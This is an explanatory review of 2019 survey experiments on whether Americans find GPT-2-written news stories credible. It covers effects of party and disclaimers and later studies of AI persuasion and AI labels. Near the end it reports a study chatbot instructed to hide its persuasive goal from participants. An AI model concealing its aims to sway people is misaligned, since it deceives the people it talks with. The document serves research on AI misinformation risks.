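# "All the News That's Fit to Fabricate": Kreps, McCain and Brundage's experiments on the credibility of AI-written news

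## GPT-2 and the origin of the study

In 2019 Sarah Kreps, Miles McCain and Miles Brundage ran three survey experiments in the United States to find out whether readers believe news stories generated by GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and whether such stories change readers' views on policy. They concluded in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) that people are largely unable to tell AI-written news from human-written news, that a reader's party affects how credible a story seems, and that reading AI-written stories does little to shift views on policy. GPT-2 is now several generations out of date, so the results describe the software and readers of 2019.

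### How GPT-2 continues a text

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages.

GPT-2 writes a story one word at a time. A user types a prompt, which in this study was the first sentence or two of a real news report. GPT-2 assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws one at random from the likelier candidates (the top 40, in one common setting) and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and a few hundred rounds produce an article. Because each new word depends on all the words before it, an opening in the style of the New York Times tends to produce more text in that style, with ambassadors, quotations and a spokeswoman who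 did not respond to a request for comment.

GPT-2 does not check facts as it generates text. For two of the experiments, the prompt came from a Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, the Wise Honest. In one continuation, reprinted in the study's *Appendix* (2020), Ted Lieu comments on sanctions as chairman of the "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee". Lieu is a real congressman, but the committee does not exist. Another continuation wrongly explains DPRK as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Some outputs were much worse, including one that drifted to the subject of Easter cake. OpenAI warned that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data. What the study can show therefore depends heavily on curation, in which people select the best few outputs.

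OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, which it distinguished by their number of parameters. These are the adjustable values inside the model: training changes them little by little until the model's predictions fit the text it learns from. The smallest version had 124 million and the largest about 1.5 billion. More parameters generally meant text that stayed coherent for longer. The study used the three larger versions, here called the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models. (Counts vary a little between sources, and 345M and 355M are the same model.)

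### Why OpenAI held the larger versions back

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, it published only the smallest version, citing the risk of misuse. Its list of possible misuses began with misleading news articles, followed by impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. OpenAI admitted that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work, but it expected that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and allow time for a debate about what to publish.

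Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision unusual for a community that normally shares its models, and described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special, and some suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity.

The fear about news articles was mostly that a text generator might remove the limit human labor placed on producing false ones. Two days after the announcement, Kahn (2019) pointed out in *This Article Is Fake News. But It’s Also The Work of AI* that people had to write the false stories that were part of the Russian effort to sway American voters in 2016. The Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg organization behind much of that material, kept its staff on 12-hour shifts, and its output depended on how many people it could hire and how fast they typed.

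In their first article on the subject, reprinted in Al Majalla as *Not Your Father’s Bots*, Kreps and McCain imagined a campaign in which a person writes the lede, the opening lines that carry the fabrication, and GPT-2 fills in the rest. In this scenario, the machine's text only has to sound topical and trustworthy enough for the reader to accept the opening. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they again warned of fake news produced without "an army of human copywriters."

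In 2019 this was only partly true. Someone still had to read a batch of GPT-2's outputs and discard most of them, although that was less work than writing. In OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) judged that it was still difficult to get convincing messages from a model consistently without significant human oversight. The three experiments tested whether readers found the text good enough, which the labor argument depends on, but did not measure cost or hours saved.

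### The staged release and Cornell's access

OpenAI published the remaining versions over the following nine months, smallest first, in what it called a staged release. It wanted to see what people did with each model before releasing a stronger one.

| Version | Public release | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | February 2019 | None |
| 355M | May 2019 | Experiments 1 and 3 |
| 774M | August 2019 | Experiments 1 and 3 |
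| 1.5B | November 2019 | Experiments 1, 2 and 3 |

Solaiman and colleagues present this as the approach OpenAI chose in February. But in its February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its stance in May. OpenAI seems to have developed the plan as it went.

In the May update, OpenAI also said it would share the unreleased models with selected researchers. By August it had four partners. Cornell University was to study how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. A center on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied automatic detection.

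Under the standard agreement that Solaiman and colleagues summarize, a partner could use the model only for approved research and had to report on progress every four weeks. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI, which had a stake in the findings, could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

Cornell did not need any of this for its first survey, which used the 355M model that anyone could download by then. It did for the 1.5B model, because all of the study's surveys with that version took place between July and October 2019, before the public release.

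### The authors and their ties to OpenAI

Kreps was a professor of government at Cornell. McCain had finished high school in 2019 and had founded Politiwatch, a group concerned with privacy and government transparency. By the time the journal article appeared, he was a student at Stanford. Brundage worked at OpenAI. He co-wrote the February announcement that warned about fake news and was the second-listed author of the November report on the release.

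In the journal article, Kreps and colleagues disclose that Kreps's personal research funds paid for the work, that OpenAI provided early access to GPT-2 in kind under a non-disclosure agreement, and that Brundage was an OpenAI employee. Kreps and McCain declare no other relationship with interested parties. However, they co-authored OpenAI's release report, contributing the part on human perception, and OpenAI generated the 900 stories for Experiment 3.

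It is hard to say whether these ties affected the results, or in which direction. A finding that readers trust GPT-2's stories would vindicate OpenAI's caution in February, while a finding that the biggest model is barely more convincing than the one before it would make the final release easier to defend. The study produced findings of both kinds. However, Kreps, McCain and Brundage deposited their data and code in a public archive at Harvard, so outsiders can rerun the analysis.

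### From magazine article to journal

Kreps and McCain published results from the first survey, of 500 people, in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2019, and OpenAI cited them that month when it released the 774M model. In November, their report on what became Experiment 3 appeared as an appendix to OpenAI's release report. Kreps and colleagues posted a working paper covering the project on February 21, 2020, and revised it that September. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published the article online on November 20, 2020, and in print in its Spring 2022 issue.

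OpenAI and the public had the findings more than a year before the journal published them. By then, OpenAI had already announced GPT-2's far larger successor, GPT-3, in 2020.

### What the three experiments share

All three experiments recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. According to the *Appendix*, about 1,500 people took part in Experiment 1, another 1,500 in Experiment 2 and about 600 in Experiment 3. The appendix dates the Experiment 1 survey with the 774M model to September 9 in the text but to August 10 in a table. The table is probably right, since the August version of OpenAI's report already compared that model with the 1.5B one.

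The samples overrepresented college graduates and Democrats. Depending on the survey, 53 to 64 percent of respondents had a college degree, against 33 percent in the 2018 General Social Survey, a long-running national poll that Kreps, McCain and Brundage used for comparison. Democrats made up 47 to 56 percent of respondents, against 32 percent in the national poll. Republicans were also somewhat overrepresented, at 28 to 31 percent against 23, so people without a party were scarce. The samples still leaned more Democratic than the national poll, with 1.6 to 1.8 Democrats for every Republican, compared with 1.4.

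Kreps and McCain argued, in their appendix to the report by Solaiman and colleagues, that this skew makes their results conservative. Better-educated people should be quicker to notice factual and grammatical errors, so the country as a whole would presumably find GPT-2 more credible than the sample did. Experiment 2 offers some support, since its respondents with degrees were generally less credulous. But the argument addresses little besides education. People who answer surveys for money may also read faster and less carefully than someone who chose to open a news story, which would make the results overstate GPT-2's credibility. Experiments 1 and 3 included one attention check, which asked for the population of the United States but told respondents to select "I don't know" whatever the answer.

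Each respondent read one randomly assigned story, so the study compared ratings between groups of readers. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups' average ratings larger than chance would produce comes from the stories. The GPT-2 stories kept the human-written prompt at the top, so every respondent began with a sentence or more of genuine journalism.

After reading, respondents rated the story as very credible, somewhat credible, not very credible or not at all credible. They also said whether they would share it on social media. In some of the analysis the researchers reduced the four ratings to credible or not credible, presumably counting both "somewhat" and "very" as credible.

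Percentages from samples of this size need a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated a survey many times with new random samples and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true figure for the whole population. For a share p among n respondents, the interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 70 percent of 125 readers call a story credible, the interval runs from about 62 to 78 percent. With 500 readers it would be half as wide. The formula accounts only for chance variation in sampling, and it cannot correct for a pool of respondents who differ from the country as a whole.

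Kreps and colleagues never asked respondents whether a person or a machine had written the story. Respondents had little reason to consider the possibility of a machine author, except for the groups in Experiment 2 that saw a warning mentioning AI-generated content. The published conclusion that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" the two kinds of text is therefore an inference from similar ratings. But a reader may suspect that a machine wrote a story and still find it credible, or may distrust a human-written story because of its politics. In the working paper's abstract, Kreps and colleagues described the first experiment as a test of "human detection." In the journal abstract they changed this to "human perceptions" but kept the conclusion about distinguishing the texts.

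In a 2019 experiment described by Solaiman and colleagues, Ippolito and colleagues directly asked raters whether a passage came from a human or a machine. Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as random guessing. University students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better.

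## Whether readers found GPT-2's stories as credible as the New York Times

Readers in Experiment 1 rated hand-picked stories from the 774M and 1.5B models about as credible as a real New York Times story, and stories from the 355M model less so. But the groups of readers were too small to show that the larger models' stories were as credible as the Times story, and every GPT-2 story opened with genuine Times reporting. Experiment 3 used stories that weren't hand-picked, but it had no Times story for comparison, and the published figures for its smallest model are inconsistent.

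### How Experiment 1 worked

All the stories in Experiment 1 started from one article, the Times report of May 21, 2019, on the seizure of the Wise Honest. Each model generated a batch of continuations of the article's opening (probably 20, although Solaiman and colleagues give 20 in one footnote and 25 in another). The researchers kept the best three or four, to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time. According to the *Appendix*, they judged the stories on grammar and spelling, factual errors such as a wrong title for a named person, and whether the story stayed on its subject.

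Kreps and colleagues first tested the 355M model on 500 people in four groups of 125. One group read the Times article, and each of the others read a different GPT-2 text. The ratings were high, so the researchers made the test harder for the 1.5B model and then for the 774M model. For half of those texts, they gave GPT-2 only the first sentence of the article, so it had to generate more of the story. About 100 people read each text.

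Kreps and colleagues describe the longer prompt as two sentences, but the reprinted texts keep the first two paragraphs of the Times article, which contain three sentences and about 90 words. Those words make up nearly a third of the shortest 355M text that respondents read.

It is also unclear who read the Times story in the later stages. For each of the two larger models, the *Appendix* lists four groups of 100 people, all reading GPT-2 texts, but its sample table counts 504 and 507 people. A fifth group reading the Times story would explain the difference, but the appendix does not describe one. If there was no such group, GPT-2's readers can only be compared with people who read the Times story in an earlier survey. Participants were not randomly assigned between the surveys, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

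### What respondents read

Parts of the 355M texts are nonsense. In one, an ambassador at the United Nations speaks of "legitimate game-show celebrations in which preparations for a nuclear test takes place".

The larger models produced cleaner sentences with false content. In one 774M text, the seized ship is the Cheonan, a South Korean warship that actually sank in 2010. In another, North Korea plans to build a nuclear-powered submarine at Japan's request. In a 1.5B text, the ship is the Maersk Alabama, an American vessel that Somali pirates hijacked in 2009. Readers need some background knowledge to catch these errors, but they could spot the problem with the game-show sentence just by paying attention.

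According to the *Appendix*, the researchers filtered out stories with obvious errors, such as Ted Lieu's imaginary committee and the false explanation of DPRK. But the appendix also reprints the texts respondents saw, and both errors appear in those from the smallest model (355M). Kreps and McCain also opened their *Foreign Affairs* article with the Lieu paragraph, which they identified as an excerpt from one of the three texts they had tested. The curation was therefore looser for the smallest model than the appendix suggests, and readers who found these stories credible missed or forgave the errors.

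### The ratings

In the first stage, 83 percent of the people who read the Times story called it credible. In the article reprinted by Al Majalla, Kreps and McCain gave figures of 72 percent for the best-rated 355M text and 58 percent for the worst. Solaiman and colleagues put the 355M average at about 66 percent.

With 125 readers per group, the 11-point gap between the Times story and the best text from the 355M model has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Even that text was probably less credible than the original, though the gap is barely larger than chance could explain. The worst text trailed by 25 points, far outside the margin.

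Still, a majority of readers found each 355M text credible, including the one with the game shows. This suggests that many people will answer "somewhat credible" about anything that looks like a news report. The experiment included no deliberately poor human-written story to measure how many people would do so.

Readers' willingness to share the stories varied even less than their credibility ratings. About a quarter of those who read the Times story said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible 355M text was statistically indistinguishable.

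Solaiman and colleagues report that stories from the two larger models received ratings of around 75 percent, statistically similar to those of the Times. One text from the 774M model scored higher than the real article. In a summary for the American Political Science Association, Kreps and colleagues wrote that readers found these models' stories "equally credible" to the Times piece, and in one case more so.

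### Why a missing difference does not show equality

"Equally credible" is stronger than the data allow. Suppose that two groups of 100 people read different stories, and that 75 percent of each group call their story credible. The 95% confidence interval on the difference is

0 ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 100),

or about 12 percentage points either way. A GPT-2 story that was really 10 points less credible than the Times story could easily produce this result.

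If the right comparison is with the 83 percent from the first stage, the larger models trailed by about 8 points, with an interval from roughly −3 to 19. That difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the stories were equally credible. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as trivial, then find that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of five points, they would need nearly 600 readers per group, even if the two ratings came out identical.

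The 774M text that beat the Times is also less remarkable than it sounds, because it was one of eight texts from the two larger models. If all eight had a true rating of 75 percent, the highest would typically score about 81 percent by chance in groups of this size.

There were so few stories that adding readers would not have solved the whole problem. The best and worst 355M texts were 14 points apart, while the average for that model was only about 9 points from the average for the larger ones. With three or four texts per model, one lucky choice can change the ranking. An early version of OpenAI's report described cases in which the 774M model outperformed the 1.5B model, but after follow-up work, Solaiman and colleagues judged the 1.5B model generally better.

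### The effect of a true opening

Kreps and McCain kept the Times opening to imitate a campaign in which a person writes a false opening, but the one they used was true. The United States had announced the seizure about two months before the first survey, so anyone who remembered the news had a good reason to call the story credible regardless of what followed the opening. Experiment 1 therefore shows that a story with a credible opening often remains credible when GPT-2 writes the rest, but it did not test whether readers would believe a story with a false opening.

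The shared opening also makes the ratings more similar, because people who read the first paragraph closely and skim the rest will rate either story much the same. The more people read this way, the smaller the difference between GPT-2 and the Times will look. Some of the texts for the larger models had a one-sentence opening, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The choice of North Korea as a subject probably also helped GPT-2. Few Americans can check the name of a North Korean ambassador from memory. Nearly 90 percent viewed the country unfavorably at the time, so threats and bluster from its diplomats would match what most readers expected. A story about a reader's own town might have seemed less credible, but Experiments 1 and 3 did not test this, since both used the same article.

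The ratings are indirect and mixed evidence for the journal abstract's claim that people largely cannot tell AI-written text from human-written text. Readers gave the 355M texts lower ratings, and Experiment 2 found a gap between human-written and GPT-2 stories. A 2019 test by Gehrmann and colleagues, which Solaiman and colleagues describe, supports the claim better. Untrained people who tried to pick out machine-written text were right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. With a tool that highlighted statistically unusual words, they were right 72 percent of the time.

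### Experiment 3 and the uncurated stories

Experiment 1 tested only GPT-2's best stories. People running a campaign with thousands of stories may not want to read them all before publishing, so in October 2019 the researchers tested stories that nobody had selected.

OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of the same Times article. A short program called StoryCleaner then deleted advertising lines and invitations to subscribe, cut each story off where the model had marked the end, and dropped the last paragraph if it broke off mid-sentence. It did not discard any story, however bad. The researchers drew 200 of the 300 stories at random for each model and showed nearly every respondent a different one, which largely solves the problem of having only a few texts per model.

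The design has two weaknesses. No group read the Times article, so the experiment can compare the models only with each other. The researchers also ran a separate survey for each model instead of randomly assigning readers to models. The three samples were similar, but the share with a college degree rose from 58 percent for the 355M model to 64 percent for the 1.5B model. If graduates are harder to convince, the results would slightly understate the larger models' advantage.

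Respondents rated how believable and how accurate their story was, and how clearly it explained the event, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total, which could range from 3 to 12, to a credibility index from 1 to 10. A reader who gave the favorable "somewhat" answer to all three questions would give the story a 7. The three ratings tended to agree, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this agreement with a maximum of 1) between 0.80 and 0.84.

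OpenAI's report and the later journal article give these averages:

| Model | Respondents | OpenAI's report, 2019 | Journal article, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 203 | 6.07 | 6.65 |
| 774M | 199 | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 207 | 6.91 | 6.93 |

In both versions, readers rated the average uncurated story from the larger models just below "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear, which is a fairly high score for text that no person had checked.

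The 774M and 1.5B models' scores differ by about 0.2 points. The reliability figures in the *Appendix* imply a standard deviation of about 2 points within each group, so the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 0.4 points either way. The 1.5B model may therefore be somewhat better or no better.

In their appendix to the report by Solaiman and colleagues, Kreps and McCain argued that the 1.5B model's advantage lay in its best stories. Nineteen of about 200 readers gave a 1.5B story a perfect score, compared with 14 for the 774M model. The counts were the same for a score of 9. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, even with the two scores combined.

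### How readers explained their ratings

Participants in Experiment 3 also explained why they called a story credible or not. Many answers were more about whether the events seemed likely than about the text. One reader of a 1.5B story wrote that it "fits with how N. Korea behave". A reader of a 355M story thought it sounded like something Trump would let happen. Others mentioned quotations, official sources or a neutral tone, all of which GPT-2 can imitate without any factual basis.

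One reader objected that a 774M story had left the United States out of the UN Security Council, and another noticed a story about two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But according to Solaiman and colleagues, many participants who noticed inaccuracies or missing sources still based their score on how plausible the story was. They also found that believability mattered more to readers than accuracy and varied less between the models. This would help explain why a larger model gained so little credibility by making fewer errors, since readers were already excusing them.

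Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none wrote that the story had no human author. This is only weak evidence that people failed to recognize machine-written text, because the question did not raise the possibility that a machine wrote the story. Kreps, McCain and Brundage also published only a selection of the answers, with no count of how many people gave each kind of reason.

### The conflicting figures for the 355M model

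The conclusion depends on which average for the 355M model is right. If it is 6.07, the model scored 0.65 points below the 774M model, well beyond the margin of 0.4, and Kreps and McCain were justified in calling it "significantly less effective" in 2019. If it is 6.65, the gap is 0.07 points, and the experiment showed no clear benefit from a larger model at any step.

In the *Appendix*, the researchers also compared the models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of scores instead of only the averages. The test finds the point on the scale with the largest gap between the share of 355M readers who scored their story at or below that point and the same share of 774M readers. The largest gap was 0.609 in one direction and 0.055 in the other.

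These gaps put a lower limit on the difference between the averages. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the difference between two averages equals the sum of the gaps at the points from 1 to 9. One of the nine gaps is 0.609, and the other eight can each offset it by at most 0.055. The averages must therefore differ by at least

0.609 − 8 × 0.055 ≈ 0.17.

The journal article's averages differ by only 0.07, so if the appendix's test used the same ten-point index, the averages and the test result cannot both be right.

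The 2019 figure passes this check but could still be wrong. The test result is hard to reconcile with either version, because two bell-shaped sets of scores with a standard deviation of 2 points would need averages about 3.4 points apart to produce a gap as large as 0.609, and neither publication reports a difference close to that. The replication data that Kreps and colleagues deposited at Harvard should settle the question.

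## Party, warnings and views on immigration

In Experiment 2, readers found a news story more credible when its slant matched their party, and a disclaimer made GPT-2's stories less credible. None of the stories measurably changed readers' views on immigration. The groups were too small to show that the two parties responded differently to the disclaimer. They were also too small to detect a shift in views of two to four points, the typical effect in later studies where people read one AI-written message on a divisive policy.

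### Nine stories about the migrant caravan

For Experiment 2, the researchers chose a subject that already divided Americans, the caravans of Central American migrants heading for the US border. They took one report each from the Huffington Post on the left, the Associated Press in the center and Fox News on the right, and did not tell readers which outlet the reports came from. Each report had three versions: the original, a GPT-2 story that continued its opening, and the same GPT-2 story under a disclaimer. About 167 of the 1,506 respondents read each of the nine texts.

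The disclaimer warned that the article might contain false or misleading information, possibly meant to provoke anger. It included the words "Don't be fooled" and listed doctored images, false attributions, statements taken out of context and, last, AI-generated content. Readers who trusted a story less after seeing the disclaimer may have been reacting to any of these.

None of the original stories carried the disclaimer, presumably because the researchers wanted to imitate a platform that flags only synthetic stories. The experiment therefore can't show whether the disclaimer would have reduced trust in accurate reporting just as much. If it would have, it wouldn't help readers tell true stories from false ones.

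Kreps and colleagues write in the journal article that they prompted GPT-2 with two sentences of each report, but in the appendix they write that they used one. The reprinted texts support the appendix, since each GPT-2 story shares only its first sentence with the original.

Two coders ranked 20 outputs to find the best, but the stories they chose still have obvious flaws. The left-leaning one quotes Eric Holder as attorney general, a post he had left in 2015. The center one digresses to a meeting held by the president of Ukraine.

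The original reports also differ in subject as well as slant. The Huffington Post wrote about LGBTQ migrants who had faced discrimination within the caravan, while Fox News wrote about migrants with criminal records. With only one report per slant, a reader's preference might come from the events described. GPT-2 also didn't reliably preserve the slant. Its continuation of the Huffington Post story mentions a congressional hearing that called for tougher border security.

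### How Democrats and Republicans rated the stories

The journal article gives average credibility ratings on the four-point scale, where 4 means "very credible":

| Readers and story | Original | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, Fox News (congenial) | 3.35 | 3.02 | 2.71 |
| Republicans, Huffington Post | 2.98 | 3.00 | 2.53 |
| Democrats, Huffington Post (congenial) | 3.19 | 2.86 | 2.51 |

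Democrats rated the original Fox News story 2.68. Republicans rated the original story that suited their politics 0.37 points higher than the other original, and Democrats rated theirs 0.51 points higher. No outlet was named, so Kreps and colleagues concluded in their summary for the American Political Science Association that readers had worked out each story's slant from its content.

The ratings also qualify the study's main claim that people largely can't distinguish AI-written news from real news. Supporters of each party rated the GPT-2 version of the story that suited their politics 0.33 points below the original, equivalent to one reader in three scoring it a point lower.

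Whether chance could explain this gap depends on the number of readers. About 28 percent of respondents were Republicans and 47 percent Democrats, which works out at roughly 47 Republicans and 78 Democrats for each text. If the ratings within a group have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, a reasonable guess for a four-point scale, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of n readers is

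1.96 × 0.75 × √(2/n).

The margin of error is about 0.30 points for Republicans and 0.24 for Democrats, so the gap of 0.33 is just outside the margin for Republicans and clearly outside it for Democrats. Combining the two parties gives the same gap with a margin of about 0.19, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Republicans, however, rated the two versions of the Huffington Post story almost identically. Partisans may have rated the GPT-2 version of their own side's story lower partly because it had lost some of the slant they liked. That explanation would fit the Huffington Post continuation but not the Fox News one, which stays on criminal migrants. Garbled passages in the Fox News continuation, including one in which NASA has access to an immigration bulletin, may have put readers off.

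### Whether the parties responded differently to the disclaimer

Democrats' rating of their congenial GPT-2 story fell by 0.35 points when it carried the disclaimer, and Republicans' rating of theirs fell by 0.31. In the journal article, Kreps, McCain and Brundage call only the Democrats' drop significant and treat the Republicans' as no effect. The drops are similar in size, but the Republican groups were smaller, so their margin of error was wider and their drop was about as large as that margin.

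To show that the parties differed, the researchers would have to compare the two drops in credibility directly. The drops differ by 0.04 points, with a margin of error of about 0.38. The simplest reading is that the disclaimer lowered the credibility of a congenial story by about a third of a point for supporters of both parties.

Kreps and colleagues also wrote that Republicans were more receptive to the disclaimer on the uncongenial story, where their rating fell by 0.47. But that drop was only 0.16 points larger than the one for the Fox News version, and the margin of error on the difference was about 0.43. Among Democrats, the disclaimer had no effect on the Fox News version, which the researchers attributed to the story's already low credibility. This is plausible, though a rating near 2.7 could still have fallen considerably.

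In the appendix, Kreps and colleagues report that people who read news online every day were less credulous, better at discerning GPT-2's text and more responsive to the disclaimer. However, the survey question asked how often people got political news from television, radio, newspapers or online outlets, so the result applies to frequent news consumers in general. They also found that women were almost 10 percent more likely than men to call a story credible despite the disclaimer.

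### Why views on immigration did not move

After reading, respondents said whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay the same, and whether they favored a major expansion of the wall on the Mexican border. Their answers followed party lines and did not depend measurably on which story they had read. Republicans who doubted a story shown with the disclaimer supported the wall as strongly as other Republicans. Those who read the Huffington Post story did not react against it by becoming more eager to reduce immigration.

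Kreps and colleagues explained that attitudes were "fairly immobile" and that sounding credible is different from persuading, at least on the topics they studied. They suggested that content aimed at particular racial or ethnic groups, like some Russian material in 2016, might work better. In the journal article they added that propagandists may want to entrench existing views or make people distrust the news in general, rather than convert anyone. Experiment 2 could not test for an effect on distrust because it did not measure respondents' trust in the news media.

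The experiment could also have missed a real effect because of its design. Respondents gave their views on immigration only after reading, so the researchers could not measure how any individual's views had changed. Everyone read about the caravan, so no group's views could serve as a neutral baseline.

The small groups made this worse. If answers to the five-point immigration question had a standard deviation of one point within each party, the margin of error for comparing two texts would be about 0.3 points for Democrats and 0.4 for Republicans, or 8 to 10 percent of the scale's length. Combining the three versions of each story would still leave a margin of 4 to 6 percent. A news report that shifted views by 3 percent of the scale would probably have appeared to have no effect.

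### Later experiments with a single text

Researchers have since found effects of about that size. In November and December 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on 4,829 Americans for *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025). Participants gave their views on each policy before and after reading, and a control group read a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing. The AI-written messages raised support by 3.6 points out of 100 for a smoking ban and by 1.8 for a ban on assault weapons. Messages written by ordinary people had about the same effect. When asked who had written the text, about 94 percent of those who read an AI-written message chose some kind of human author, nearly the same as for human-written messages. The 2019 study offers less direct evidence that readers fail to notice machine authorship.

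Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also studied views on immigration in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of most of their 1,862 American participants, and one of their questions was almost the same as the 2019 question about the level of immigration. A single generic message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, so views on immigration can be changed, though not easily.

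These messages differed from the 2019 stories in purpose as well as quality. They argued for a policy, while the caravan stories described events and left readers to draw conclusions. A false news story might influence readers by giving them a false belief, which the questions about immigration and the wall would not measure.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, measured that kind of effect with GPT-3. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. They asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall. Among people who had not read an article, 24.4 percent agreed, compared with 43.5 percent after a GPT-3 article and 47.4 percent after the original propaganda.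 When people picked the best outputs or improved the prompts, GPT-3's articles were at least as persuasive as the originals.

The increase of 19 percentage points was much larger than the two to four points for policy views. This may be because few readers would have had a firm opinion about Saudi funding for the wall, and some may have repeated what they had just read. One article can persuade many people of an unfamiliar claim while barely affecting a political position they have held for years.

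Larger models did little to change this for single texts. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) compared messages from 24 models in a survey of 25,982 people. The leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. The small difference between GPT-2's two largest versions in Experiment 3 fits this pattern, although that experiment measured credibility rather than persuasion.

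### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike GPT-2, which could only supply a text to read, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections, and most research on AI persuasion in 2025 and 2026 has tested conversations.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats directly as part of a set of experiments with 76,977 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.9 points. With GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent, or 3.6 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36 to 42 percent of the original change. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

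Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for a six-turn conversation over a single message. This conflicts less with the British result than it seems. Their single messages had an effect of around 3 points, so a conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive would add only 1.2 to 1.6 points, and their study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more.

Newer models have had larger effects on immigration views. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Conversations with four chatbots raised the share of Americans in favor by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video with a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven turns and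 about 600 words from the chatbot, so the comparison is partly between a short appeal and a long one.

The amount of text does seem to matter. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

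These results don't overturn the 2019 finding, which concerned news articles rather than chatbots, but they make it a poor guide to what AI can now do to political opinions. The volunteers in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a stranger or a machine, which a campaign would first have to get people to do.

### Labels and warnings since 2019

The 2019 disclaimer combined an explanation of how the text was made with a warning that it could mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two separate kinds of label. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labeling a headline AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy a third as much as labeling it false. Most of the disclaimer's effect in Experiment 2 therefore probably came from the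 warning about false information.

The closest later parallel to Experiment 2 is a British survey reported in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 people an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label reduced perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for it. Wang and colleagues drew their sample at random from British addresses, so their result is a better guide to a whole population than one from Mechanical Turk.

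A label may not even affect perceived accuracy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message about one of four little-discussed policies. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Readers who were told that an expert AI model had written the message changed their views about as much as readers who saw no label (a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0) and judged the message about as accurate. The label's effect did not vary by party, which gives further reason to doubt the party difference reported in 2019.

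In conversations, telling people a chatbot's purpose has reduced its influence much more than telling them it is a machine. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). It moved attitudes by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. Readers of a news article usually have no such clue that an AI wrote it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result may not apply to AI-written content in feeds.

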